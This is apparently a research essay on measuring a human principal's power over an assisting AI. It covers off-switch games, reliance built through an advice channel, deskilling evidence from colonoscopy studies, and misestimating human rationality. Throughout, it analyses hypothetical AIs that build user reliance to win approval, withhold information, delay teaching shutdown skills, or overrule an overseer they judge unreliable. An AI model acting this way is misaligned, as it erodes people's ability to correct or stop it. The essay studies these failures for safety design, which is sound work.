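| Taking over predictable decisions | Ellis and colleagues tested this for code, where the programmer could reject each suggestion |
| Restricting other people | Yang and colleagues found this in simulations, including deliberate freezing |
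| Making her behaviour or her wants less predictable | Not tested |
| Neglecting controls she rarely uses | Not tested |
| Adding options without limit | Not tested |

The Overcooked set-up could test the first of these more directly. An experimenter could give the simulated cook several new controls without teaching it what they do, then check whether the assistant makes more of them available as the number of finished dishes falls.

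## When the AI can change what the principal understands

A bounded measure needs a model of what the principal knows and how she would act, and an AI can change both by teaching her, confusing her, persuading her or taking over tasks she used to do herself. Whoever defines the measure therefore has to choose whether to model her as she was before the AI acted, as she is now, as she will be once the AI has taught or persuaded her, or as she would be after reflecting with all the information she could want.

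### Which version of her the model describes

Suppose the model is a list of the six outcomes whose buttons she can find, and the designers drew it up while she still had the old panel. When the AI installs the new panel, her average chance falls from 6/16 to 5/16, because she no longer recognizes two of the buttons. The frozen model still counts all six, plus a one-in-ten chance at each of the other ten, so it gives a rise to 7/16. Because the model doesn't change when she forgets or learns something, the AI's score doesn't fall if it confuses her, and it has no reason to teach her. The advantage of freezing the model is that the AI can't raise its score by reshaping her.

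Using the principal's understanding "now" could mean two things. If the AI judges its next action by what she understands when it chooses, it gains nothing by teaching her, because she hasn't had the lesson yet. If it judges each later moment by what she will understand at that moment, the lesson makes a difference, and an AI that plans ahead is using a model of her future self.

Heitzig and Potham use a model of this forward-looking kind. Their goal-conditioned policy specifies how the principal behaves in every state of the world, and the state depends on what the AI has done so far. They assume that she adapts to what she has seen the AI do, but not that she knows what it plans to do. In an appendix, they also let her reliability β vary from state to state, which gives the AI a reason to seek states where β is higher. It could raise β by training her or letting her sleep. It could also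 keep her out of situations in which she chooses badly, which may include the emergencies in which an overseer has to decide.

Using ideal reflection as the standard assumes a perfect principal again. With full information, she scores 16/16 on the new panel with or without labels, and with only the evidence in front of her, she still reasons from it perfectly. Ideal reflection is more useful for the separate question of whether she would approve of a change in what she wants. Even then, the AI would have to predict her verdict on its own conduct.

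### Labels, training and a voice command

Suppose the new panel is in place and the AI is deciding what to do next. It could put honest labels on all the buttons. It could train her, through praise and discouragement, to want only the four outcomes she can already produce. Or it could add a voice command, so that she names an outcome and the AI presses the button for her. These are her average chances of getting what she wants with one press or one command:

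| What the AI does | Her understanding beforehand | Her later understanding, all sixteen goals weighted equally | Her later understanding, weighted by what she will then want | Ideal reflection with full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5/16 | 5/16 | 5/16 | 16/16 |
| Adds honest labels | 5/16 | 16/16 | 16/16 | 16/16 |
| Trains her to want only the four | 5/16 | 5/16 | 16/16 | 16/16 |
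| Adds a voice command | 16/16 | 16/16 | 16/16 | 16/16 |

She could already say what she wanted, so the voice command gets the full score even under the frozen model, provided that model includes the possibility that she tries it. An AI scored on her earlier understanding would therefore do things for her and never explain how to do them herself.

The training gets the full score only if the weights change to match what she wants. The AI would then use labels or training, whichever was easier. Heitzig and Potham suggest combining their measure with a belief about her actual goals that the AI keeps updating, to get something between a goal-agnostic AI and an ordinary assistant, but this combination would reward this kind of training. Harms avoided the problem by fixing the distribution of values in advance, although his separate penalty for changed values also discourages honest lessons that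 change her mind.

Of these choices, it seems best to predict her later skills but keep the list of goals and their weights fixed. Labels then score well and the training gains nothing. But the AI can still steer her by choosing what to teach. Suppose it has an hour, and she needs ten minutes to learn an ordinary button but the full hour to learn how to shut the AI down properly. Teaching her six ordinary buttons would raise her average chance to 11/16, whereas teaching her the shutdown procedure would raise it only to 6/16. An AI that chose the buttons every day would keep putting off teaching her oversight for as long as there were easier things to teach.

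### Power that works only through the AI

People exercise much of their power through others. Queen Alice got her dinner through her servants, and a driver depends on mechanics she has never met. Heitzig and Potham's axioms don't distinguish between a goal the principal reaches herself and one the AI reaches for her when she asks. That seems right for choosing music, where a voice command is as good as a button.

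A principal's average chance of getting what she asks for seems to be the wrong measure of her power to correct the AI that carries out her commands. Suppose the AI obeys her 99% of the time and disobeys only when something has gone wrong with it. If those are also the only times she wants to stop it, that average is 99%, but her chance of stopping the AI when she wants to is zero.

The voice command may also make her less able to manage without it. On the new panel she can fall back on the four buttons she knows, with an average chance of 5/16. If she stops using them and forgets them, she can only press buttons at random, and the average falls to 1/16. This doesn't affect her score as long as we model the voice command as working.

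A voice command can therefore be part of the principal's power over everything else without adding to her power over the AI. To have power over the AI, she needs a control that still works when the AI doesn't cooperate.

### Planning for the AI's own failure

Heitzig and Potham's remedy is to make the AI plan as if it might fail. They add to its world model a chance above 1 − γᵣ, at every step, that it stops working temporarily or permanently. Here γᵣ is the factor by which the AI discounts people's later power. With γᵣ = 0.99, the model would include more than one expected failure per 100 steps, which is within the AI's effective planning horizon.

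Suppose the AI can either add the voice command or teach her six more buttons, and that the panel works without the AI. With the voice command, her chances are 16/16 while the AI works and 5/16 once it has failed. With the lesson, they are 11/16 throughout. If we average her chances over discounted time, which is simpler than Heitzig and Potham's full formula, the AI prefers the lesson when it expects a chance of permanent failure above about 1 in 119 per step. Their minimum failure rate is just high enough for this. If the AI could teach only three buttons, it would prefer the lesson only if that chance were above about 1 in 37.

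Real systems may fail much less often than this. The designers would then be making the AI plan on an assumption they know to be false, and the AI would give up some useful services that would rarely have failed.

The case an overseer fears most is worse than a machine that stops working, so Heitzig and Potham suggest a second version, in which the AI expects that it may become permanently corrupt and try to minimize people's power. They reverse the sign of people's power in every corrupt state, and of the long-term score wherever the AI becomes corrupt.

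This version requires more than honest labels, which are enough if the AI merely stops. A hostile AI could swap the labels or rewire the buttons, so an AI planning for that would have a reason to give the principal controls that it couldn't alter later. It would also have a reason not to accumulate switches that only it can read, because its hostile successor would inherit them.

Heitzig and Potham's usual formula for the future gives most weight to the periods when people have the least power, but reversing the signs makes it give most weight to the periods when they have the most. Suppose one option gives the principal 3 bits of power at each of two moments, and another gives her 4 bits at the first and none at the second. With the parameters set to 1 and no discounting, the usual formula scores the steady 3 bits much higher (2 against −0.09). With the signs reversed for a future under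 a corrupt AI, the 4 bits followed by nothing score slightly higher (4.09 against 4). The AI would therefore prepare her for one good moment in the hostile period rather than give her lasting protection.

### Comparing her with someone who had no advice

A forum reader of Harms's essays proposed a different remedy, which is to count as the principal's power only what results from her own efforts. This would be measured by comparing how well she does with how well someone else would have done. The someone else could be a principal the AI never advised, or a weak AI model given advice and instructions to complete the task. The reader hoped that an AI scored this way would try to be comprehensible to its principal without giving power to anyone who merely followed instructions.

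On the panel, both comparisons score labels and the voice command the same. Someone with no advice has an average chance of success of 5/16, which rises to 16/16 with either one, so the first comparison gives the AI 11/16 for each. A weak model that can read a word and repeat it also succeeds every time with either one, so the second comparison gives the AI zero for each.

The second comparison also rewards the AI for being obscure. Suppose the AI writes its labels as riddles that she solves nine times in ten and the weak model can't solve at all. She still knows four of the buttons, so her average chance is 14.8/16, and the weak model's is 1/16. The AI scores 13.8/16 with riddles and 0 with plain labels. As in Harms's formula, the AI can raise its score by lowering the subtracted term, here the weak model's chance.

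Removing the AI before measuring her works better:

| What the AI provides | Compared with no advice | Compared with a weak model | Compared with no advice, after removing the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain labels | 11/16 | 0 | 11/16 |
| Riddles as labels | 9.8/16 | 13.8/16 | 9.8/16 |
| Voice command | 11/16 | 0 | 0 |

The last column compares what she can do alone after the AI's help with what she could have done alone if the AI had never helped. Plain labels score highest and the voice command scores zero. This measure is too strict for ordinary conveniences, since people don't need to be able to do everything a machine does for them, but it suits the controls an overseer needs when the machine is at fault.

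### Losing power to an adviser

In the voice command example, the AI follows the principal's instructions, but she can also lose power by following the AI's advice. Researchers have long proposed making an advanced AI safe by "boxing" it, which here means letting it only answer questions. The person can then ignore its answers. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, objects that she may stop ignoring them. In his example, a driver asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them, and after a year she can't reconstruct the route on her own.

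Oberman's model has a single number ε for reliance, the share of her behaviour that follows the advice. At each step she carries out her own plan with probability 1 − ε and does what the message directs with probability ε. Reliance then changes according to

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(mₜ)(1 − εₜ),

where η(mₜ) is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. Flattering or habit-forming messages have a high η.

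He sets four conditions on a power measure for this setting:

- It must not depend on a probability distribution over goals.
- It must measure the ability to change outcomes, not how good the outcomes already are.
- The AI's power must be zero if its messages have no effect, and equal to that of an AI acting directly if she follows all of them.
- It must yield a single number for how much she has lost.

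He uses these conditions to reject Turner's POWER, because it averages over a distribution of goals and also gives a high score to someone who receives large rewards whatever she does. He also rejects channel capacity, because a loss in bits doesn't measure how much less the principal can get of what she wants. He considers Heitzig and Potham's measure the closest to his own.

Her power in Oberman's sense is what she can guarantee. For a utility function u, which assigns a value to each combination of state and action, it is

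W_u(x, ε) = max over π of [min over σ of V_u(π, σ)],

where x is the state of the world, π is her plan for the times she acts on her own, σ is the AI's choice of messages and V_u is the discounted total of u. Her power is the whole collection of these values, one for every utility function. One situation gives her at least as much power as another if it guarantees her at least as much for each of them. Oberman measures the AI's power differently, by how far it could move events from the course they would have taken, because a capacity for destruction also makes it powerful.

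Using the minimum makes the measure deliberately pessimistic. Oberman takes this approach from the republican idea of freedom, on which a person is unfree if someone else could interfere with her at will, even if they never do. Suppose the principal chooses in each round between a hard task worth 1 to her and an easy one worth 0, and would always choose the hard one on her own. Even if the AI always recommends the hard task, so that she gets 1 every round, she can guarantee only 0.1 when ε is 0.9, because the AI could switch to recommending the easy one.

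His disempowerment index compares what she could have attained with no AI at the start, by her original values, with what she can expect to attain from time t onwards:

Dis_t = V_alone(x₀) − E[V_t].

The index adds two losses and subtracts the help the AI actually gives beyond the worst it could do. The first loss comes from changes to the world that leave the principal worse off even if she now ignores the AI. The second is how much her reliance on the AI reduces what she can guarantee. The index can therefore be zero with a kind AI even when she can guarantee less than before.

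### What Oberman proves

The main lemma is that more reliance never increases what the principal can guarantee, whatever she values. It assumes what Oberman calls Echo: for any action she might take, the AI has messages that recommend that action and have the same effect. An AI with more influence can then imitate one with less by sometimes telling her to do what she was about to do anyway. If each round is worth between 0 and 1, her loss from reliance is at most ε/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9 and ε = 5%, that limit is 5 out of a possible 10, so a small degree of reliance can cause a large loss over a long period.

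Oberman then asks what an AI would do if its reward were the user's approval. He assumes that approval in each round is q + αε, where q depends on the message and α is the extra approval that comes from reliance. The AI can give the most helpful answer, or it can give one that builds reliance but costs c in immediate approval. Building reliance pays only if the AI's discount factor is above

γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ)).

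With α = 1, c = η = 0.1 and no fading, γ* is 0.5. At γ = 0.45 the AI always gives the helpful answer. At γ = 0.55 it spends two rounds building reliance, which raises ε from 0 to 0.19, and gives the helpful answer from then on. At γ = 0.99 it keeps building reliance until ε is about 0.99. The reward is the same in all three cases, and the AI's only goal is approval.

A single safety check at the start doesn't prevent the AI from increasing the principal's reliance on it. Suppose a developer confirms that the principal ignores the AI at first and that no message can shift her behaviour by more than her current reliance. The second condition is always true, even as the AI raises her reliance to almost 1, because reliance is defined as the share of her behaviour that messages can shift. Oberman proves that a check based on her initial reliance can't limit the loss unless it also accounts for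 how far ahead the AI plans.

A better safeguard is a cap on reliance that the AI can't affect, which limits how much of her guarantee the principal can lose. Another is to erase the reliance with frequent resets, so that the AI has no reason to build any. With η = 0.01, c = 0.1, α = 1 and γ = 0.95, the AI's best policy is never to build reliance if sessions last 15 rounds, but to build it if they last 16. Neither safeguard undoes changes the AI has already made to the world or restores skills the principal has lost through disuse, a loss Oberman doesn't model.

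The index is unusual in whose understanding it counts. It always compares the principal with the person she was at the start, and her values never change. She also acts perfectly when she acts on her own, so on the new panel she would be certain of all sixteen outcomes if she ignored the AI, even though she knows only four of the buttons. Labelling the buttons would therefore add nothing.

The model also leaves out a reader who uses advice to make a better plan of her own, such as a driver who infers from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and takes a third route. Oberman shows that such a reader can guarantee at least as much as someone who never uses the advice in this way, but no more than she could with no AI at all. It is an open question whether her guarantee falls steadily as reliance grows. A natural extension would include her knowledge in the state of the world, so that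 teaching could raise what she can do alone.

Oberman offers the guarantee as a way to detect lost power, not as something for an AI to maximize. With the state of the world held fixed, the guarantee is at its maximum when the principal ignores the AI, however good its advice. The reliance equation is also very simple. Reliance depends on how habit-forming the messages are and not on how good the advice is, whereas a real driver might start checking again after a few wrong turns. The results are proofs with numerical checks, and nobody has fitted the model to data from people.

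### Disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about approval and reliance from 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude assistant during one week in December 2025. The four researchers, two of whom were at Anthropic, consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's real values, so they mostly looked for conversations that could lead to disempowerment.

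One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated each type of risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The most common severe risk was that of distorting the user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The severe rates for handing over value judgements and actions were lower, but each was still above 1 in 10,000.

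About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use. In one pattern, which resembles Oberman's driver, users asked the AI what to write to a romantic partner, apparently sent its text with little or no change, and came back for the next message, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more.

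Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as regret or an action based on a false belief. Some users, for example, sent messages the AI had written and later said the messages didn't sound like them. The researchers found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. These rates are probably too low, because people who regret taking advice may never return to tell the AI.

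In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential were rated positively more often than average. This fits Oberman's assumption that reliance brings approval but doesn't establish it, because people who leave ratings may be unusual and the study can't show whether users approved because they relied on the AI. The share of rated conversations with at least moderate potential also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but one possible explanation is a change in who leaves ratings.

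The ratings are only moderately precise. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

The study can't settle whether people are losing the ability to act without the AI, because it measures what happens to users in single conversations, not what they are able to do. Its definition of disempowerment also excludes most lost skills, counting only those a person needs to see the world accurately, judge by her own values or act on them. Sharma and colleagues don't count forgetting how to navigate by the stars once you have satellite navigation, for example. An overseer's ability to stop an AI would presumably be one of the skills that count, but a study of transcripts wouldn't show whether she still had it.

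### Doctors after the AI is switched off

Measuring lost skill requires testing people without the AI, as researchers have done with doctors who perform colonoscopies. Some of these doctors now use software that marks possible growths on the screen. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

The best-known result comes from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the software arrived. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

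The doctors may have become worse at detection without AI, but the comparison wasn't randomized and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so a heavier workload could explain the fall in detection. Fewer than half of the later examinations were done without AI, and those patients may have differed from the earlier ones. Budzyń and colleagues concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection without it (quoted by HMP Global Learning Network).

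A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The trial counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a substitute for the adenoma rate that doesn't require laboratory results:

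| | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among the less experienced doctors while they had the AI was statistically significant. Their rate after the AI was removed was almost the same as at the start once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between individual doctors (an odds ratio of 1.03, where 1 means no change), though the unadjusted rate was higher.

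The trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the change includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues expected the improvement to last after they removed the software, but found no evidence that it did. A measure that modelled the less experienced doctors with the software running would have shown a clear gain in their power to find polyps, even though there is no good evidence that they became better at finding them on their own.

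## When the model of the principal is wrong

A bounded measure depends on a description of the principal, and that description can be wrong even if the AI has done nothing to change her. Heitzig and Potham take the description as given, and they say that "wishful thinking" is especially likely in the model of human behaviour.

### Overrating and underrating her

In their menu problem with ζ = 2, the AI offers a Boltzmann-rational principal about e^β − 1 buttons, so its choice depends entirely on its estimate of β. This is what happens if it confuses β = 2 with β = 3:

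| True β | AI's estimate | Buttons offered | Chance of pressing the right one | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits |
| 2 | 3 | 19 | 29% | 0.69 bits |
| 3 | 3 | 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 80% | 1.94 bits |

Overrating the principal halves her chance of success. The AI wouldn't know this from its own calculations, because it expects her to succeed 53% of the time and to score 2.40 bits. If it could influence its own estimate of her, it would have a reason to overrate her, because raising the estimate from 2 to 3 adds 1.31 bits to the score it expects, even though her real score falls by 0.41 bits.

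An AI that underrates the principal gives her a panel she uses well, but it has no buttons for thirteen outcomes that the larger panel would have included. If one of the thirteen is the AI's shutdown, she has no chance of bringing it about.

Overrating the overseer lowers the score by 0.41 bits and underrating her lowers it by 0.46, so the two mistakes are about equally bad by this measure. With ζ = 2, the loss depends only on the ratio of the offered menu's length to the best length. Three times too many buttons are therefore as bad as three times too few, and the small difference between the two losses comes from rounding. The measure gives a designer who is unsure about β no reason to prefer the shorter menu. An overseer might have a reason, because if both menus include a stop button, she would find it much more often on the shorter one.

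### Deciding whether to wait for her

An AI also needs an estimate of her competence to decide whether to let her overrule it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It has an action in mind and three choices. It can act at once and bypass her, switch itself off, or wait while she decides whether to allow the action or switch it off. Its incentive to wait is

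Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0),

where U is the value of the action to her, π(U) is the probability that she allows it, and switching off is worth 0. If she always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her, because she will block it only if it is bad.

Suppose an AI thinks its action has a 90% chance of being worth 1 to the principal and a 10% chance of being worth −1. Acting at once is worth 0.8 on average. Waiting for the principal to decide is worth 0.9 if she is never wrong, and 0.9 − ε if she makes the wrong decision with probability ε. The AI therefore waits only if it thinks she is wrong less than 10% of the time, which is less often than it expects to be wrong itself.

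With these values, a Boltzmann-rational principal is wrong 4.7% of the time if β = 3 and 11.9% if β = 2. An AI that believes β is 3 will wait for her decision, and one that believes it is 2 will act without her. On the menu, a low estimate of her competence only meant a short and fairly safe panel.

The AI waits more often when a bad result would do more harm. If the bad result is worth −5 instead of −1, acting at once is worth only 0.4, and the AI waits for anyone whose error rate it believes is below 36%.

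Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction).

Here π′(U) is how steeply her willingness to allow the action rises with its value. A correction is a decision that overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term is large if the robot is unsure of U and her decisions depend strongly on what is good for her. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if she overruled it just as often but at random. A robot that is certain of U will wait only for a human who never makes a mistake.

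Their example of a case where deferring would be wrong is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car shouldn't offer the child an off switch, because a toddler could hardly tell what was wrong with its driving. That judgment is correct for a toddler, but an AI that wrongly judged its overseer just as unable to spot its mistakes would also deny her an off switch.

A designer can't solve this just by making the AI very unsure of itself. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Making it more uncertain strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less useful, especially if it has many possible actions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) similarly concludes that a robot that is too uncertain has a strong incentive to wait but is too inefficient to be of much use.

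### Orders that look like mistakes

In the off-switch game the human makes one decision, whereas in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) she gives a robot a series of orders. The robot uses them to work out what she wants and decides each time whether to obey. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. The less rational she is, the more the robot eventually gains by sometimes disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants, because her orders are weaker evidence.

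A simple case shows how underrating her would affect an order to stop. Suppose a panel has two buttons, Stop and Continue, and the AI believes that she wants it to stop at only one step in 100. This table gives the probability it assigns to her really wanting to stop after she has pressed Stop, if getting the button she wants is worth 1 to her and her slips are independent:

| Times she presses Stop | AI believes β = 2 | AI believes β = 3 | AI believes β = 6 |
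|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 7% | 17% | 80% |
| Twice | 36% | 80% | 99.9% |
| Three times | 80% | 99% | Almost 100% |

If β is really 6, her first press should convince the AI. An AI that assumes β is 2 would treat that press as a slip, and she would have to press two more times to make it equally confident.

This also happens partly because the AI started out thinking she was unlikely to want to stop. If it had started with even odds, then for any β above zero, the first press would have made it think she more likely wanted to stop than not. Milli and colleagues prove a related result about a robot that has no prior opinion about her preferences and acts on whichever preferences make her orders most probable. A wrong β doesn't change what this robot does, because it only multiplies all the estimated preferences by the same number and leaves their order unchanged. A wrong β can change the actions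 of the best possible robot, which combines her orders with prior beliefs.

This is another argument for an AI that forms no belief about its principal's goals, as Heitzig and Potham propose. Their AI can still have the problem, though, because their measure can favour taking a choice away from someone the AI considers unreliable.

Milli and colleagues also examine a robot whose model leaves out something the human cares about. Her orders then look less sensible than they are, so the robot obeys too seldom and can do worse than one that obeys blindly. They suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order, but also checks whether it would have obeyed that order if it had never received any others. A robot with no prior opinion should find that it nearly always would have. If it often wouldn't have, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying after the trial.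 In simulations with a ten-order trial, a robot that made this check did better than one that didn't when its model was incomplete, and just as well when its model was complete.

The check would not show that the AI had underrated her, because it compares her orders with the actions of a robot that is insensitive to β, so a wrong β does not change the result.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

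A principal who reasons perfectly may still lack information that the AI has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the human and the AI different private information and assume that they want exactly the same thing. In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and these are the values of running the code:

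| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75, and no other policy does as well. So even an AI that shares her aims and never doubts her reasoning will sometimes act without asking her.

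The AI's best policy can be to ask less often when the principal knows more. In a variant with three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the AI should ask every time if she sees only the first digit. If she sees the whole number, it should ask about one type of code and run the other without asking, which raises the average value from 1 to 1.33. She can then infer which type of code the AI has from whether it asks. Knowing the full version number lets her make good use of this signal, but the AI can send it only by sometimes not asking.

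Garber and colleagues show that the AI can always defer to its principal without loss if she knows everything it knows, or if it can tell her everything it has observed. But letting it send her a few more messages can make it defer less.

Another model has a more limited human, who draws no conclusion from the fact that the AI has asked her. Extra information can make the results worse for her, so the AI could have an incentive to keep her less informed. An AI that mistook a capable principal for someone like this might therefore withhold information that the principal would have used well.

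*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* removes the AI's opinion of the principal from the decision. Its AI has a separate objective of waiting for the human, which outranks being useful at the task, so in the one-step game it waits however often she is wrong. The AI in the example, which is 90% sure of its action, would wait for a principal who is wrong 40% of the time, although this lowers the expected value from 0.8 to 0.5. She keeps control even if the AI misjudges her. But the paper's proof that people benefit overall assumes that she switches the AI off whenever she has reason to expect a better result. If she doesn't, the AI will still obey her, but the results may be bad.

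### Why watching her doesn't settle it

An AI might try to learn how competent its principal is by observing her. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that observation alone can never be enough. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where the reward function R represents what she wants and the planner p turns R into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any R, some planner would produce the same behaviour, so the behaviour doesn't rule out any R.

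Someone who always turns the left tap and gets hot water may want hot water and know how to get it. She may instead want cold water and always choose the wrong tap. Or she may not care about the temperature and turn the left tap out of habit. Her attainment probability is 100% under the first explanation and zero under the second. Under the third, she has no temperature goal to attain.

Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit equally well, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help identify what a principal wants. They measure the simplicity of a pair (what she wants and how she acts on it) by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A very short program can turn a description of her behaviour into a pair in which she wants to do exactly what she does. Another can turn it into a pair in which she wants nothing. The account most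 people would find reasonable takes longer to describe because it includes the details of her biases. Reversing both parts of that account, so that she wants the opposite of everything and always does whatever serves those wants worst, adds almost nothing to its length.

Part of the argument is informal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the reasonable account was the shortest. But more observations wouldn't solve the problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows exactly what the principal would do in every situation. They conclude that the observer also needs assumptions about what people want or how they fall short of it, and that these can't come from observation alone. People seem to share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

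An AI could overestimate the power of the principal with the new panel. She presses all sixteen buttons equally often, as would a perfect principal with the same range of goals. If the AI assumed she was competent, it would record every outcome as one she had wanted and calculate her individual power as 4 bits, although with ζ = 2 it is 2.03.

The AI might benefit from noticing how often she undoes a press, but this would be evidence of a mistake only if the AI assumed that people undo what they didn't want, rather than that she enjoys variety.

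*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to separate a person's competence from her goals. In a calibration phase, she is given a known goal and gives the robot feedback as if that goal were hers. The robot finds the rationality level β that best explains her feedback, then uses it to infer her real goals later. The method assumes that she pursues the assigned goal about as well as she would pursue her own.

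Ghosal and colleagues tested this with simulated people on small grids. The robot received five pieces of feedback on each of four known goals, then five more that it used to choose among 1,000 possible reward functions. When the simulated people were very unreliable, the robot that had fitted β did significantly better than one that assumed β = 1, and about as well as one that had been told the true value. They report that fitting β also helped with simulated people who had systematic biases, and with real people.

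Overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it. If the principal never makes a mistake, her true goal remains one of the best explanations of her choices whatever β the robot assumes. But suppose she once chooses an option worth 0 to her over one worth 1. A robot that knew her goal would consider this mistake 27% likely if it assumed β = 1, but only 5% likely if it assumed β = 3. A robot that doesn't know her goal is therefore quicker to conclude that she wanted the worse option if it assumes the higher β. Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing a low β when no good estimate is available.

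### Allowing for a wrong estimate

Their advice suits a robot that is trying to learn what someone wants from a few choices and has no strong opinion to begin with. It doesn't transfer easily to an AI that has to decide whether to overrule her. Suppose an AI knows only that β is either 2 or 3. This table shows what several ways of handling the uncertainty would lead it to do, both on the menu with ζ = 2 and in the off-switch example where it is 90% sure of its action:

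| How the AI handles its uncertainty | Buttons | Success if β = 2 | Success if β = 3 | Off-switch decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes β = 3 | 19 | 29% | 53% | Waits for her |
| Assumes β = 2 | 6 | 60% | 80% | Acts without her |
| Gives both values even odds | 13 | 38% | 63% | Waits for her |
| Keeps the largest possible loss small | 11 | 42% | 67% | Waits for her |

If the AI assumes the lower value, the principal gets a panel she can use but loses her veto. An AI that planned for the worst case would also assume the lower value, because both the menu and the decision to wait are worth less if she is less reliable.

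The last row does better than the others overall. With eleven buttons, her score is within about 0.11 bits of the best possible, whichever value is true. The AI risks losing 0.02 by waiting if β is 2, and 0.05 by acting alone if β is 3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest further research on policies that work for a range of possible humans. Choosing the range is hard because if it includes a principal who is wrong half the time, an AI using this rule would no longer wait.

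A designer could instead have the AI use different estimates of the principal's capability for different decisions. The AI could assume that she is less capable than she seems when it decides how many controls to give her, and more capable than she seems when it decides whether to overrule her. The second assumption fits Milli and colleagues' recommendation to err on the side of obedience as long as robots have unreliable models of people. But an AI that maximizes a single power score using a single model of the principal can't make both assumptions. The designer would need a separate rule about deference, such as the one in *Core Safety Values*.

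Heitzig and Potham's AI uses soft maximization, meaning that it doesn't always take the highest-scoring option. This is partly to protect against errors in the model, but in the menu example it can make things worse. Suppose the AI wrongly believes that β is 3 and can offer anything from 1 to 100 buttons. If the soft-maximization parameter and the other exponents are set to 1 and the future gets almost no weight, the AI chooses each menu with probability proportional to the effective number of goals it expects her to have. It then offers more than 19 buttons about 80% of the time, because most of the available menus are that long. If β is really 2, she presses the right button about 20% of the time on average, compared with 29% under full maximization. Soft maximization helps only if enough of the alternatives to the AI's best guess are safer than that guess.

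### Asking her what a button does

A single number for reliability also hides what a principal does and doesn't know. If the AI gave the principal with the new panel a series of known goals, as Ghosal and colleagues did, she would succeed in 5 cases out of 16. The best-fitting β would be about 1.9. A model with that β would give her a 31% chance of reaching each goal, when she is certain to reach four and has about an 8% chance at each of the others. With ζ = 2, it would put her individual power at 0.64 bits instead of 2.03. The AI also couldn't use the model to tell which buttons to label.

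A more direct test is to ask the principal what a button will do, then press it and compare the result with her answer. This largely avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the AI doesn't have to know what she wants, only that she is trying to answer correctly. The hotel guest with the crossed pipes would say that the left tap gives hot water, and the test would reveal her false belief, which no value of β can represent. The principal with the new panel would name four outcomes correctly. If she had to guess the rest, she would get one more right on average, so the test should let her say that she doesn't know.

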